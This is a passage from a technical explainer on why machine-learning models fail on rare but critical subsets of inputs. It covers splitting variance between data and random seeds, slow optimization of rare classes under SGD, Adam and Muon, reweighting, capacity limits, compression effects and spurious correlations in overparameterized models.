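The estimation error on the subset is −100 points, so the limits of the training data reduced the error there. With more data in the same proportions, C would eventually fit best, and completing the training would then raise the error on the subset to 100%. Optimization error can also be negative. If C fits the training data best and training stops early at B, the optimization error on the subset is −40 points. The approximation error can't be negative, because the best possible model gives the best answer to every input, so no other model can do better on any subset.

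A negative term means that reducing average error further may increase error on the critical subset. If the model with the lowest average error has to rely on a pattern that is wrong on the subset, the conflict is structural, and a developer can remove it only by changing the training objective or the set of available models.

### Causes that share a term

Bias and variance can each reflect more than one of the four explanations. If a model is too small to learn the night pictures, nearly every retrained model will get them wrong, and the error will appear as bias. The error will also appear as bias if the model is large enough but every run stops before learning them. Variance depends on both which rare examples a training set happens to include and the random seed. Chen and colleagues leave the seed out by assuming that a training set fully determines the model. In practice, a new training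 run usually has a new seed as well, so the seed's effect is mixed with that of the data.

Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort the causes the same way in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*. They list a model's limited expressive power and incomplete optimization under bias, and the choice of training data and the starting weights under variance.

Data scarcity can also cause bias. If night pictures are so rare that every training set has only two or three, most models may miss them, and the main prediction will be wrong. This kind of bias shrinks as examples are added, so a learning curve can help identify it. To tell capacity limits from optimization failure, a developer has to check errors on the training examples and try other models or longer training.

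Retraining on new data samples cannot by itself separate variance caused by the data from variance caused by the random seed. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023) trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffend. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the models split almost evenly, although average error rates differed little between racial groups. Such predictions are close to arbitrary, but the experiment does not show how much of the disagreement would remain if only the seed changed.

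### Crossing data samples with seeds

To tell the two apart, a developer can draw several training samples and train on each of them with the same set of seeds. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, analysed such results with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(h \mid S)\big]}_{\text{seed}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[h \mid S]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

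Here $h$ is the model's output for one input, such as the probability that a lane is closed, $S$ is the training sample and $O$ is the seed. The first term measures how much the output varies between seeds on the same training sample, averaged over samples. The second measures how much the output, averaged over seeds, varies between training samples.

The following table gives the outputs of four runs for two pictures:

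| | Picture 1, seed 1 | Picture 1, seed 2 | Picture 2, seed 1 | Picture 2, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sample A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Data sample B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For picture 1, the total variance is 0.05. Changing the seed moves the output 0.1 above or below the sample's average, which gives a seed term of 0.01. The two samples' averages are 0.8 and 0.4, which gives a data term of 0.04, or 80% of the total variance.

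For picture 2, both samples have an average of 0.5, so the formula attributes the whole variance of 0.16 to the seed. But both seeds also have an average of 0.5, and grouping the runs by seed first would attribute everything to the data. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid this ambiguity with a third term for the interaction:

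$$V_{\text{data}}=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h\mid S]),\qquad V_{\text{seed}}=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h\mid O]),\qquad V_{\text{both}}=\mathrm{Var}(h)-V_{\text{data}}-V_{\text{seed}}$$

All the variance for picture 2 comes from the interaction between seed and data, which means that which seed does well depends on the data. In a simplified model they could analyse mathematically, Adlam and Pennington found that this kind of interaction caused a sharp peak in error when the model was just large enough to fit its training data. Averaging models over either seeds or data samples removed the peak.

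A large data term on the critical subset points to data scarcity. If the models have equal held-out error, a large seed term points to underspecification.

A few practical details affect the result:

- One seed setting may be enough. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the random changes to training images produced as much variance as varying all three.
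- Resampling exaggerates scarcity. A bootstrap sample draws examples from the original training set with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. If the original set has 30 examples of the critical subset, a bootstrap sample of the same size will contain about 19 different ones on average.
- Averages over a few seeds still contain some seed variance. With ten seeds per sample, a tenth of the seed variance remains in the averages and would look like an effect of the data, so it needs to be subtracted.
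- Language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this source of variance by asking each question several times. Without that step, a difference between two answers could look like a difference between two training runs.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether data or seeds matter more. Neal and colleagues trained 100 small image classifiers at each of several widths, using ten data samples and ten seeds. Once the networks were wide enough to fit their training data easily, the seed's share of the variance fell as width increased, while the data's share levelled off and became the larger of the two. Yen and colleagues found that starting weights often mattered most in neural operators, which are networks that stand in for slow physics calculations. One of their experiments crossed 50 training sets with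 15 sets of starting weights. But Yen and colleagues split the variance in a model's overall error, whereas Neal and colleagues split the variance in its individual predictions.

That difference matters for a critical subset because errors on particular inputs can vary even when overall error is stable. Yen and colleagues checked whether 15 models trained on a single dataset could predict the range of errors across all 50 datasets. They usually could for overall error, given a reasonably fine grid of output points. For individual test cases, the estimated upper end of the range was off by more than 10% in about 65% of cases for one type of network and 11% for another. Developers should therefore compute the data and seed terms on the critical subset itself, since a breakdown of the average error may be wrong for that subset. If the subset is small, they also need to include the test cases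 in the analysis. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for agents that navigate simulated maps, with separate terms for the training seed, the difficulty of each map, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, and the randomness of each attempt.

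## Optimization failure: training never fits the rare cases

An optimization failure already shows in a model's errors on the training examples, whereas bias and variance describe its errors on new inputs. Rare cases are especially prone to this failure because they have little influence on each training step.

### Why rare cases take longer

The training loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is an average too. If the data consist of groups with shares $\pi_g$ and average losses $L_g$, then

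$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_g \pi_g \nabla L_g(w)$$

A group's pull on the weights is therefore proportional to its share of the data. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a deliberately simple model. Each group has its own weight $w_g$, whose correct value is zero, and its own loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}w_g^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\pi_g$, so after $t$ steps

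$$w_g(t) = (1-\eta\pi_g)^t\, w_g(0)$$

Suppose that there are two groups, with shares of 0.999 and 0.001, and that the step size is 1. The table gives each quantity as a percentage of its starting value:

| Steps | Prediction error, common group | Prediction error, rare group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 0 | 90% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 37% | 0.014% |
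| 4,600 | about 0 | 1% | 0.00001% |

The average loss falls by 99.9% in the first step, so training would look finished on a loss plot. After 1,000 steps the average loss has fallen by more than 99.98%, but the rare group still has 37% of its initial error. Reducing the rare group's error to 1% of its initial value takes about 4,600 steps in total.

A larger step size doesn't help much. At a step size of 2, the common group's weight jumps back and forth across zero and shrinks by only 0.2% per step. At step sizes slightly above 2, the weight grows without limit.

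In a real network, the groups share most of their weights. Learning to see lane markings on ordinary roads also helps in construction zones, so a rare group may improve faster than in this example. It may also improve more slowly, or get worse for a while, if training on common cases moves a shared weight in the direction that increases the rare group's error.

### Why Adam fits rare classes sooner

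Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adam, for many years the default optimizer for large networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In the two-group example, the group's share appears in both the gradient and the divisor, so it cancels out. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, makes this easy to see:

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g - \eta\,\frac{\pi_g w_g}{|\pi_g w_g|} = w_g - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(w_g)$$

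Both weights now approach zero at the same speed, although with a fixed step size they end up oscillating around it.

Language is a natural place to look for this effect because a few words are very common and most are rare. Kunstner and colleagues trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small and divided the words it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, the loss on the rarest group was higher after 15,000 steps than at the start. The Adam optimizer reduced the loss on every group.

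Another of their experiments helps rule out other explanations. They took ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each and added 10,240 new classes with five images each, made by putting a small barcode in the corner of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data. Adam made progress on both halves with the same network, so the network's size doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained on the barcoded images alone, gradient descent reached a negligible error within 200 steps, so the images weren't unusually hard either. Each step used the whole dataset, so rare classes were never missing from a batch.

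For a simplified problem with $c$ classes, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent, the loss on class $k$ after training time $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency. A class that is 1,000 times rarer needs 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss shrinks like $e^{-ct}$ regardless of the class's frequency.

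Adam's advantage depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that sign descent scales better than gradient descent to larger problems when the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, as is roughly true of real text, but scales worse when frequencies fall off faster.

Adam is also likely to help most when rare cases have their own weights. Rare words do, because the last layer of a language model has a separate row of weights for each word. But a pedestrian walking a bicycle may share weights with ordinary pedestrians if both are labeled just "pedestrian". Ordinary pedestrians would then largely determine the size of the gradients, so Adam would probably not take larger steps for the unusual one.

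### Muon and rare classes

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, has become a common alternative to Adam, and DeepSeek used it to train its V4 language model. It treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as a sum of separate patterns of change, then gives every pattern the same strength:

$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $G$ is the gradient, each $u_i v_i^\top$ is one pattern and $s_i$ is its strength. Common cases tend to produce strong patterns and rare cases weak ones, so this should help the rare cases.

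On a memory task it helps a lot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about fictional people. The questions fell into 32,768 classes, the largest with 196,608 training questions and the smallest with six. After 10,000 steps, the model got the first word or word fragment of the answer right at these rates:

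| Training questions per class | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| 6 | 13% | 26% | 98% |

Adam learned the classes with 24 questions slowly, but it kept improving. Its accuracy on them was only 30% after 5,000 steps, and doubling the training time nearly tripled that.

Muon's advantage over Adam is smaller or absent in other tasks. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on five classes with 5,000 images each and five with only 250. After one pass through the data, classifiers trained with Muon correctly labeled about 20% of the test images from the small classes, compared with less than 10% for two simpler optimizers. Muon's lead was largest early in training. When training started from a network pretrained on other photographs, Adam did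 best on the small classes. Worst-group accuracy was higher with Adam than with Muon on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and about the same on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

Learning every pattern at once can also do harm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position gave away the answer. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first, which helps only if the network should be relying on that feature. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD on images without the pixel.

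In another of their experiments, a network had to convert four items from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, but training covered only some of the pairings. SGD and a simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD could handle the other pairings. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) raises a similar concern about fine-tuning, where Muon tends to memorize examples before it has fully learned the patterns in them. A developer who switches to Muon to fit rare cases should therefore check that the error also drops on rare cases outside the training data.

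According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), random variation between small batches makes Muon learn features one at a time again, starting with the dominant ones. Results from large batches may therefore not carry over to small ones.

### Low-precision training

Even with the same optimizer, less precise arithmetic can slow the learning of rare cases. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small language models on fictional biographies in which each fact appeared between 1 and 256 times. They compared the usual 16-bit numbers with a simulation of NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many occurrences of a fact to recall it equally well, although their overall loss was only 0.5% higher. When the researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many occurrences, and their loss was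 about 2% higher.

The average hid the delay because half of the fact-related text in the first test was about facts that had appeared 256 times, which both kinds of model had learned. The loss rose by 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 for facts seen at least 32 times.

Rounding adds noise to the gradients. The noise makes each step less accurate and also shortens it by enlarging Adam's divisor. Raising the step size to compensate did not eliminate the need for extra exposures. Lu and Zhang's version of NVIDIA's recommended training recipe closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures needed, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a developer who judged the recipe by its loss would overestimate how well it worked.

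### Gradient starvation

When a network learns one feature quickly, this can slow its learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this gradient starvation. It happens because an example loses influence as the model learns to classify it correctly. With the usual logarithmic loss, an example's influence on the model's output is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

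Suppose 1,000 training pictures show closed lanes, all marked by an illuminated arrow board, and 980 of them also show cones. At first the model gives each picture a 0.5 probability of showing a closed lane. Each picture's pull towards using the arrow board is 1 minus that probability, so the total pull is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If the model then learns to recognize cones and gives the 980 pictures a probability of 0.99, their pull falls to 980 × 0.01 = 9.8. The 20 pictures without cones, still at 0.5, contribute 10. The total pull is now about 20, or 4% of what it was, so the model may learn very slowly that an arrow board alone means a closed lane.

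How easily this happens depends on how strong the misleading feature is and how often it gives the right answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simple linear model in which the misleading feature dominates:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ is the strength of the misleading feature, $\beta_c$ is the strength of the reliable one, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the misleading feature agrees with the right answer. If $\alpha$ is 75%, the misleading feature has to be more than twice as strong as the reliable one. If $\alpha$ is 99%, it only has to be about 2% stronger.

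Longer training does not always help. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. After a slight shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Training longer, switching to Adam and changing the architecture all failed to make it use the vertical position too.

That network's problem was underspecification rather than optimization failure, because it had almost no training loss and the training data allowed more than one solution. In the cone example, the 20 pictures without cones rule out a model that relies on cones alone. If the model still gets those 20 wrong at the end of training, optimization failure may be the cause.

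### How to recognize an optimization failure

The sign of an optimization failure is a high error on the subset's training examples that falls with longer training, another optimizer or reweighting, while the model's size stays fixed. Each of these tests needs some care:

- **Longer training.** Many training schedules reduce the step size to zero by the end, so simply continuing would change nothing. The developer has to rerun training with a longer schedule or raise the step size again.
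- **Another optimizer.** A step size that suits SGD may be far too large for Adam. Kunstner and colleagues searched for a good step size separately for each optimizer, which makes their comparison fairer.
- **Reweighting.** Success means a lower ordinary error on the subset. A change in the reweighted loss isn't enough, because the weights themselves alter it.

If the error on the other training examples rises as the subset's error falls, the model may lack the capacity to fit both. If none of the three changes helps, a capacity limit becomes more likely, though a better optimizer might still fit the subset. Wrong labels can also keep the training error high, and forcing the model to fit those labels would make the model worse.

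### Reweighting

If training example $i$ counts $v_i$ times, the reweighted loss is

$$L_v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Setting $v_i = 1/\pi_g$, the inverse of the group's share, gives every group the same total influence. In the two-group example, both weights would then reach zero in a single step. A gentler choice is $v_i = 1/\sqrt{\pi_g}$, which reduces the rare group's error 100-fold in about 143 steps, compared with 4,600 when $v_i = 1$.

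Large weights can make training with small batches unstable. With $v_i = 1/\pi_g$, each rare example has a weight of 1,000. If a batch of 100 contains one of them, a step of size 1 multiplies the rare group's error by 1 − 1,000/100 = −9, so the error grows ninefold and changes sign. The developer would have to use much smaller steps.

Kunstner and colleagues tested both weightings with SGD on four problems and measured the ordinary, unweighted loss. The gentler weights consistently beat plain SGD. The full weights were sometimes better still, but did worse on a text dataset and on photographs, because training with them optimizes a different objective from the average loss. Reweighting did not improve Adam's overall loss, but a developer may accept a slightly higher average loss in return for fewer errors on a critical subset.

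Reweighting requires knowing which examples belong to the subset. Muon does not need this information, but Vasudeva and colleagues found that it had a weaker balancing effect than explicit weights.

### Why the effect of reweighting fades

Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), tested weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the networks were indistinguishable from networks trained without weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and found the same pattern.

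The reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example. Once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by 256 makes little difference. For a problem with two possible answers, let the margin $m$ measure how strongly the model favours the right one, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. When $m$ is large, this is close to $e^{-m}$, and the weighted loss is

$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln v)}$$

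A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. This matters a lot when typical margins are around 5, but very little once they reach 100.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, used implicit bias to explain mathematically why the weights' effect fades. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to favour some of the many solutions that fit the training data over others. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes theoretical results in which the weights can still affect performance on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps, as it does in practice.

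Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, restores some of the effect. The penalty keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, so the losses never quite vanish. But the effect of a given $v_i$ then depends on the size of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

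Reweighting can still be a good remedy for an optimization failure if it helps the model fit its rare training examples sooner, even if the weights no longer matter afterwards. But if a large network already fits those examples and still fails on new ones, reweighting alone is unlikely to help. The same applies to group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training to favour the group with the highest loss, unless something keeps the training losses above zero. Discarding some of the common examples can have a more lasting effect, because the discarded examples no longer constrain the solution.

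## Capacity limits: the model is too small, or its size works against the rare cases

Better training can find good weights only if they exist. A model that is too small to fit everything will make some errors, and ordinary training leaves them where they add least to the average loss.

Suppose a small driving model has room to learn one more pattern. It could learn to tell vans from small trucks, which together make up 10% of its inputs, and cut its error on them by 2 percentage points. Or it could learn to recognize closed lanes, which make up 0.1%, and cut its error on them from 60% to zero. The first pattern lowers the average error by 0.2 percentage points and the second by only 0.06, so the model with the lowest average error doesn't learn to recognize closed lanes. It would do so only if it had room for both patterns.

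### Facts that a small language model never learns

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack, where each item has to earn its space. Let $r$ be the share of rare material in the training data and $M$ the model's capacity. In simplified form, their argument is that a model should spend capacity on the rare material only if

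$$r\,v > (1-r)\,\big|L'(M)\big|$$

Here $v$ is how much one unit of capacity lowers the loss on the rare material, and $|L'(M)|$ is how much it lowers the loss on everything else. Extra capacity brings diminishing returns on the common data, so $|L'(M)|$ shrinks as the model grows, and at some size the rare material becomes worth learning. If the loss on the common data falls in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$, the smallest share worth learning falls roughly in proportion to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a tenfold increase in size would make material about 20 times rarer worth learning.

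Gu and colleagues mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birthplace and an employer. A language model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. When the researchers kept the share fixed and increased the model's size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to over 60%. They found a similar threshold when the task was to calculate the slope between two points.

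A 20% share is large, but it covered 1.6 million separate facts, so each fact contributed very little to the average loss. The relevant frequency is that of the individual fact or situation.

Training the 70-million-weight model 16 times as long with a 20% share barely helped. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At high shares, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$, matching the delay that Kunstner and colleagues derived for plain gradient descent. At shares below 40%, it grew much faster than $1/r$. A delay far longer than rarity alone would predict therefore suggests that the rare cases are competing for capacity.

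Adding shorter restatements of the same facts to the data helped small models memorize more. So did discarding some of the biographies at random, which raises $v$ because the remaining ones appear more often. Discarding may be acceptable for biographies, but a developer could hardly choose which road hazards to leave out.

These results also make small models a poor guide to large ones. A developer who tests a dataset of rare cases on a small model may see no benefit and drop data that a larger model would have learned from. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in language models generally, which improve mostly on frequent facts and retain rare ones less reliably.

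### How to recognize a capacity limit

The sign of a capacity limit is training error on the subset that stays high under every reasonable optimizer and weighting but falls when the model grows. Extreme weightings don't count as reasonable, because a sufficiently extreme one can make almost any model fit the subset at the expense of everything else.

A model with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$ shows how this works. Let $x$ be 1 or −1, and suppose that the right answer is $x$ on ordinary inputs and $-x$ on the critical subset. With squared loss, the best setting is $w = 1-2q$, where $q$ is the subset's share of the loss:

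| Subset's share of the loss | Best $w$ | Squared error, ordinary inputs | Squared error, critical subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no reweighting) | 0.998 | 0.000004 | 3.99 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% (subset alone) | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Reweighting only moves the error from one group to the other. If the model also received an input $z$ that equals 1 on the subset and 0 elsewhere, a second weight, applied to $xz$, would remove the error, since $x - 2xz$ is right on both groups.

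Developers sometimes check capacity by training a model on the difficult examples alone, but success in this check proves little. In the last row of the table, the model fits the subset perfectly by using its only weight in a way that ruins its answers on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which models trained only on biographies stored an amount of knowledge proportional to their size, with no threshold.

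Failure in the same check is more informative. If a model cannot fit the subset even when trained on it alone, the labels may contradict one another, the inputs may lack the necessary information, the training code may have a bug, or the model may be far too small.

If the small model fits both the rare cases and the rest of the data in even one training run, capacity was not the limit. Failed runs don't prove that it was, and neither does better performance from a larger model, since larger networks can be easier to train. Pruning the larger model, which means setting many of its weights to zero, provides a further check. If the pruned model has no more nonzero weights than the small one and still fits all the data, the number of weights was probably not the problem, although their arrangement might have been.

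### What pruned networks forget

Pruning also shows which abilities a network loses as its capacity shrinks. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels. Removing 90% of the weights during training lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.68% to 72.60%.

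For each image, the researchers then compared the most common answer from the 30 pruned networks with that from 30 unpruned ones. The two answers differed on 10.27% of the ImageNet test images, 2.16% of the images in CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 16.17% of those in CelebA (celebrity faces). The affected images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of those in ImageNet correctly.

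Some of those changes are probably due to chance. When the researchers stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, accuracy hardly changed, but the usual answer still changed on 2,019 images, compared with 5,136 for 90% pruning. Bad labels also contribute. People who inspected a sample judged that the label was wrong or the image was insufficient for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

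The results for whole classes are stronger. Pruning significantly changed the accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes relative to the average. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the significance threshold used, and the 16-bit networks had 58. The average loss among the classes that did worse was much larger than the average gain among those that did better.

It is less clear whether rare groups suffer most. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested a network trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA. Pruning 95% of its weights lowered overall accuracy by only 1.3 points, but raised the false positive rate by about 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to each group's rate before pruning. The paper links the larger increase for men to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond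 women.

But a false positive is a man without blond hair whom the network labels blond, and such men are common in the data. Errors on blond men count as false negatives. By the study's own figures, the network missed 63% of blond men before pruning and about 68% afterwards, compared with 19% and about 27% of blond women. Blond men, the rarest group, had by far the highest error rate both before and after pruning, but pruning raised the rate more for blond women. One likely reason is that the full-size network already misclassified most blond men, so it had fewer correct predictions to lose.

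### Compressed language models

Many people run language models on their own computers in quantized form, with each weight stored in a few bits instead of 16. Quantizing a finished model shows which knowledge is easily lost when precision drops. This isn't exactly the same as lowering the model's capacity, because nobody retrains the weights to make the best use of the remaining precision.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 such models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words. At the heaviest compression, usually about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with under 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of its accuracy in defining the words. Granite-4.0-H-1B fell from 84% to 48%. Before compression it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, and afterwards it described the word as a possible misspelling of "dire". It could still use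 the words in sentences about as often as before, so a user might not notice the loss.

All eight of these small models lost more on rare words than on common ones, six of them significantly more. Most of the larger models lost 14% or less, although three with 3 to 4 billion weights broke down completely and another lost 43%.

Perplexity, a standard average measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to how much rare knowledge had been lost. It rose by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B and by 45% in a model with 7 billion weights, but the first lost 44% of its rare-word accuracy and the second less than 4%. Two providers' compressed versions of the same Llama model lost 61% and 44% of theirs, so developers need to test the exact file they intend to release.

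Compression can harm knowledge of popular facts proportionally more than knowledge of rare ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and tested them on well-known and obscure subjects. After moderate compression, the models were still most accurate on popular facts, but they had lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those facts than on rare ones. For one group of pruning methods, the share of accuracy retained was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for rare facts than for all facts together.

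The two studies used different tasks, and Singh and colleagues also found little damage in models of this size. Selection may matter too, as it may have with the blond men in CelebA. If a model gets only the easiest of the rare facts right before compression, those may also be the ones it still gets right afterward. A subset can keep nearly all of a very low accuracy, so for a critical subset, a developer should check the error rate after compression as well as the share of accuracy lost.

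The amount of damage a model tolerates at one size also doesn't carry over to other sizes. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled the parts of several language models that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, adjusting the damage so that each model lost the same amount of support for the right name. Other parts compensated for all of the loss in the smallest model, which has 410 million weights, but about three quarters of it remained in the largest, which has 12 billion. This is compatible with the results of Singh and colleagues, who applied the same level of compression to models of different sizes, because that compression may damage a large model less to begin with.

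### When a larger model does worse

Adding capacity fixed the failures described so far, but *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports a setting in which it made performance on rare cases worse. Overparameterization means increasing a model's size beyond the point where it can fit all its training data.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA, reweighting the loss so that blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Large networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was more than 60%, with blond men the worst group.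 Average test error fell as the networks got larger.

The same thing happened with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and the rarest group is waterbirds on land. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model too small to fit all its training data. Models that fit all of it had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

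These large models had enough capacity to get every rare training example right, but they memorized those examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

### Why memorizing the exceptions is cheaper

A large model can reach zero training error in two main ways. It can use the misleading feature, such as the background, and memorize the examples where that feature is wrong. Or it can use the reliable feature, such as the bird's shape, and memorize the examples where the shape is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorizing.

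The artificial dataset had 3,000 training examples, and the misleading feature agreed with the right answer in 90% of them. That feature was very clear, so a model relying on it had to memorize only the 300 exceptions. The reliable feature was noisy enough to point the wrong way about 16% of the time, so a model relying on it had to memorize roughly 480 examples. Relying on the misleading feature therefore required less memorization, and large models had a worst-group test error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

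Two properties of the data drive the effect:

- **The size of the majority.** If the misleading feature were right in only half of the examples, relying on it would mean memorizing 1,500. Sagawa and colleagues found that with balanced groups, large models did better on the worst group than small ones.
- **The relative clarity of the features.** The noisier the reliable feature is compared with the misleading one, the more examples a model that uses it has to memorize. When the researchers made the misleading feature noisier, the harm from extra size shrank and eventually disappeared.

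They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Among all the solutions that fit the training data with a fixed margin, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights, and each memorized example adds to their size. With $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, there are constants such that

$$\|w_{\text{misleading}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,n_{\min}, \qquad \|w_{\text{reliable}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,n$$

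If exceptions are rare enough, the first quantity is smaller, so training leads the model to rely on the misleading feature. Reweighting doesn't change this in the linear model.

A small model doesn't have enough capacity to memorize the exceptions. Reweighting makes errors on them add more to the loss, so the model reaches a lower loss by using the reliable feature. Without reweighting, those errors would add little to the loss, and the small model would use the misleading feature too.

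### Discarding common examples

If a large majority lets a model memorize fewer examples by using the misleading feature than by using the reliable one, shrinking the majority should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the size of the smallest. In the artificial data, keeping only 300 of the 2,700 common examples would leave 600 in total. A model using the misleading feature would still have to memorize 300 of them, but one using the reliable feature would have to memorize only about 95.

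For CelebA, this subsampling left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network. The two networks had nearly the same average error. With subsampling, larger networks also had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

However, the average error was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for a large network trained normally on all the images. Subsampling also requires group labels, and discarding common examples can remove other rare cases that nobody has labelled.

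### Why ordinary training gives a different result

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested how model size affects worst-group performance when developers do not know the groups and so cannot reweight. They trained several families of image and language models in many sizes. Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any comparison. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs. A pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error on Waterbirds about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

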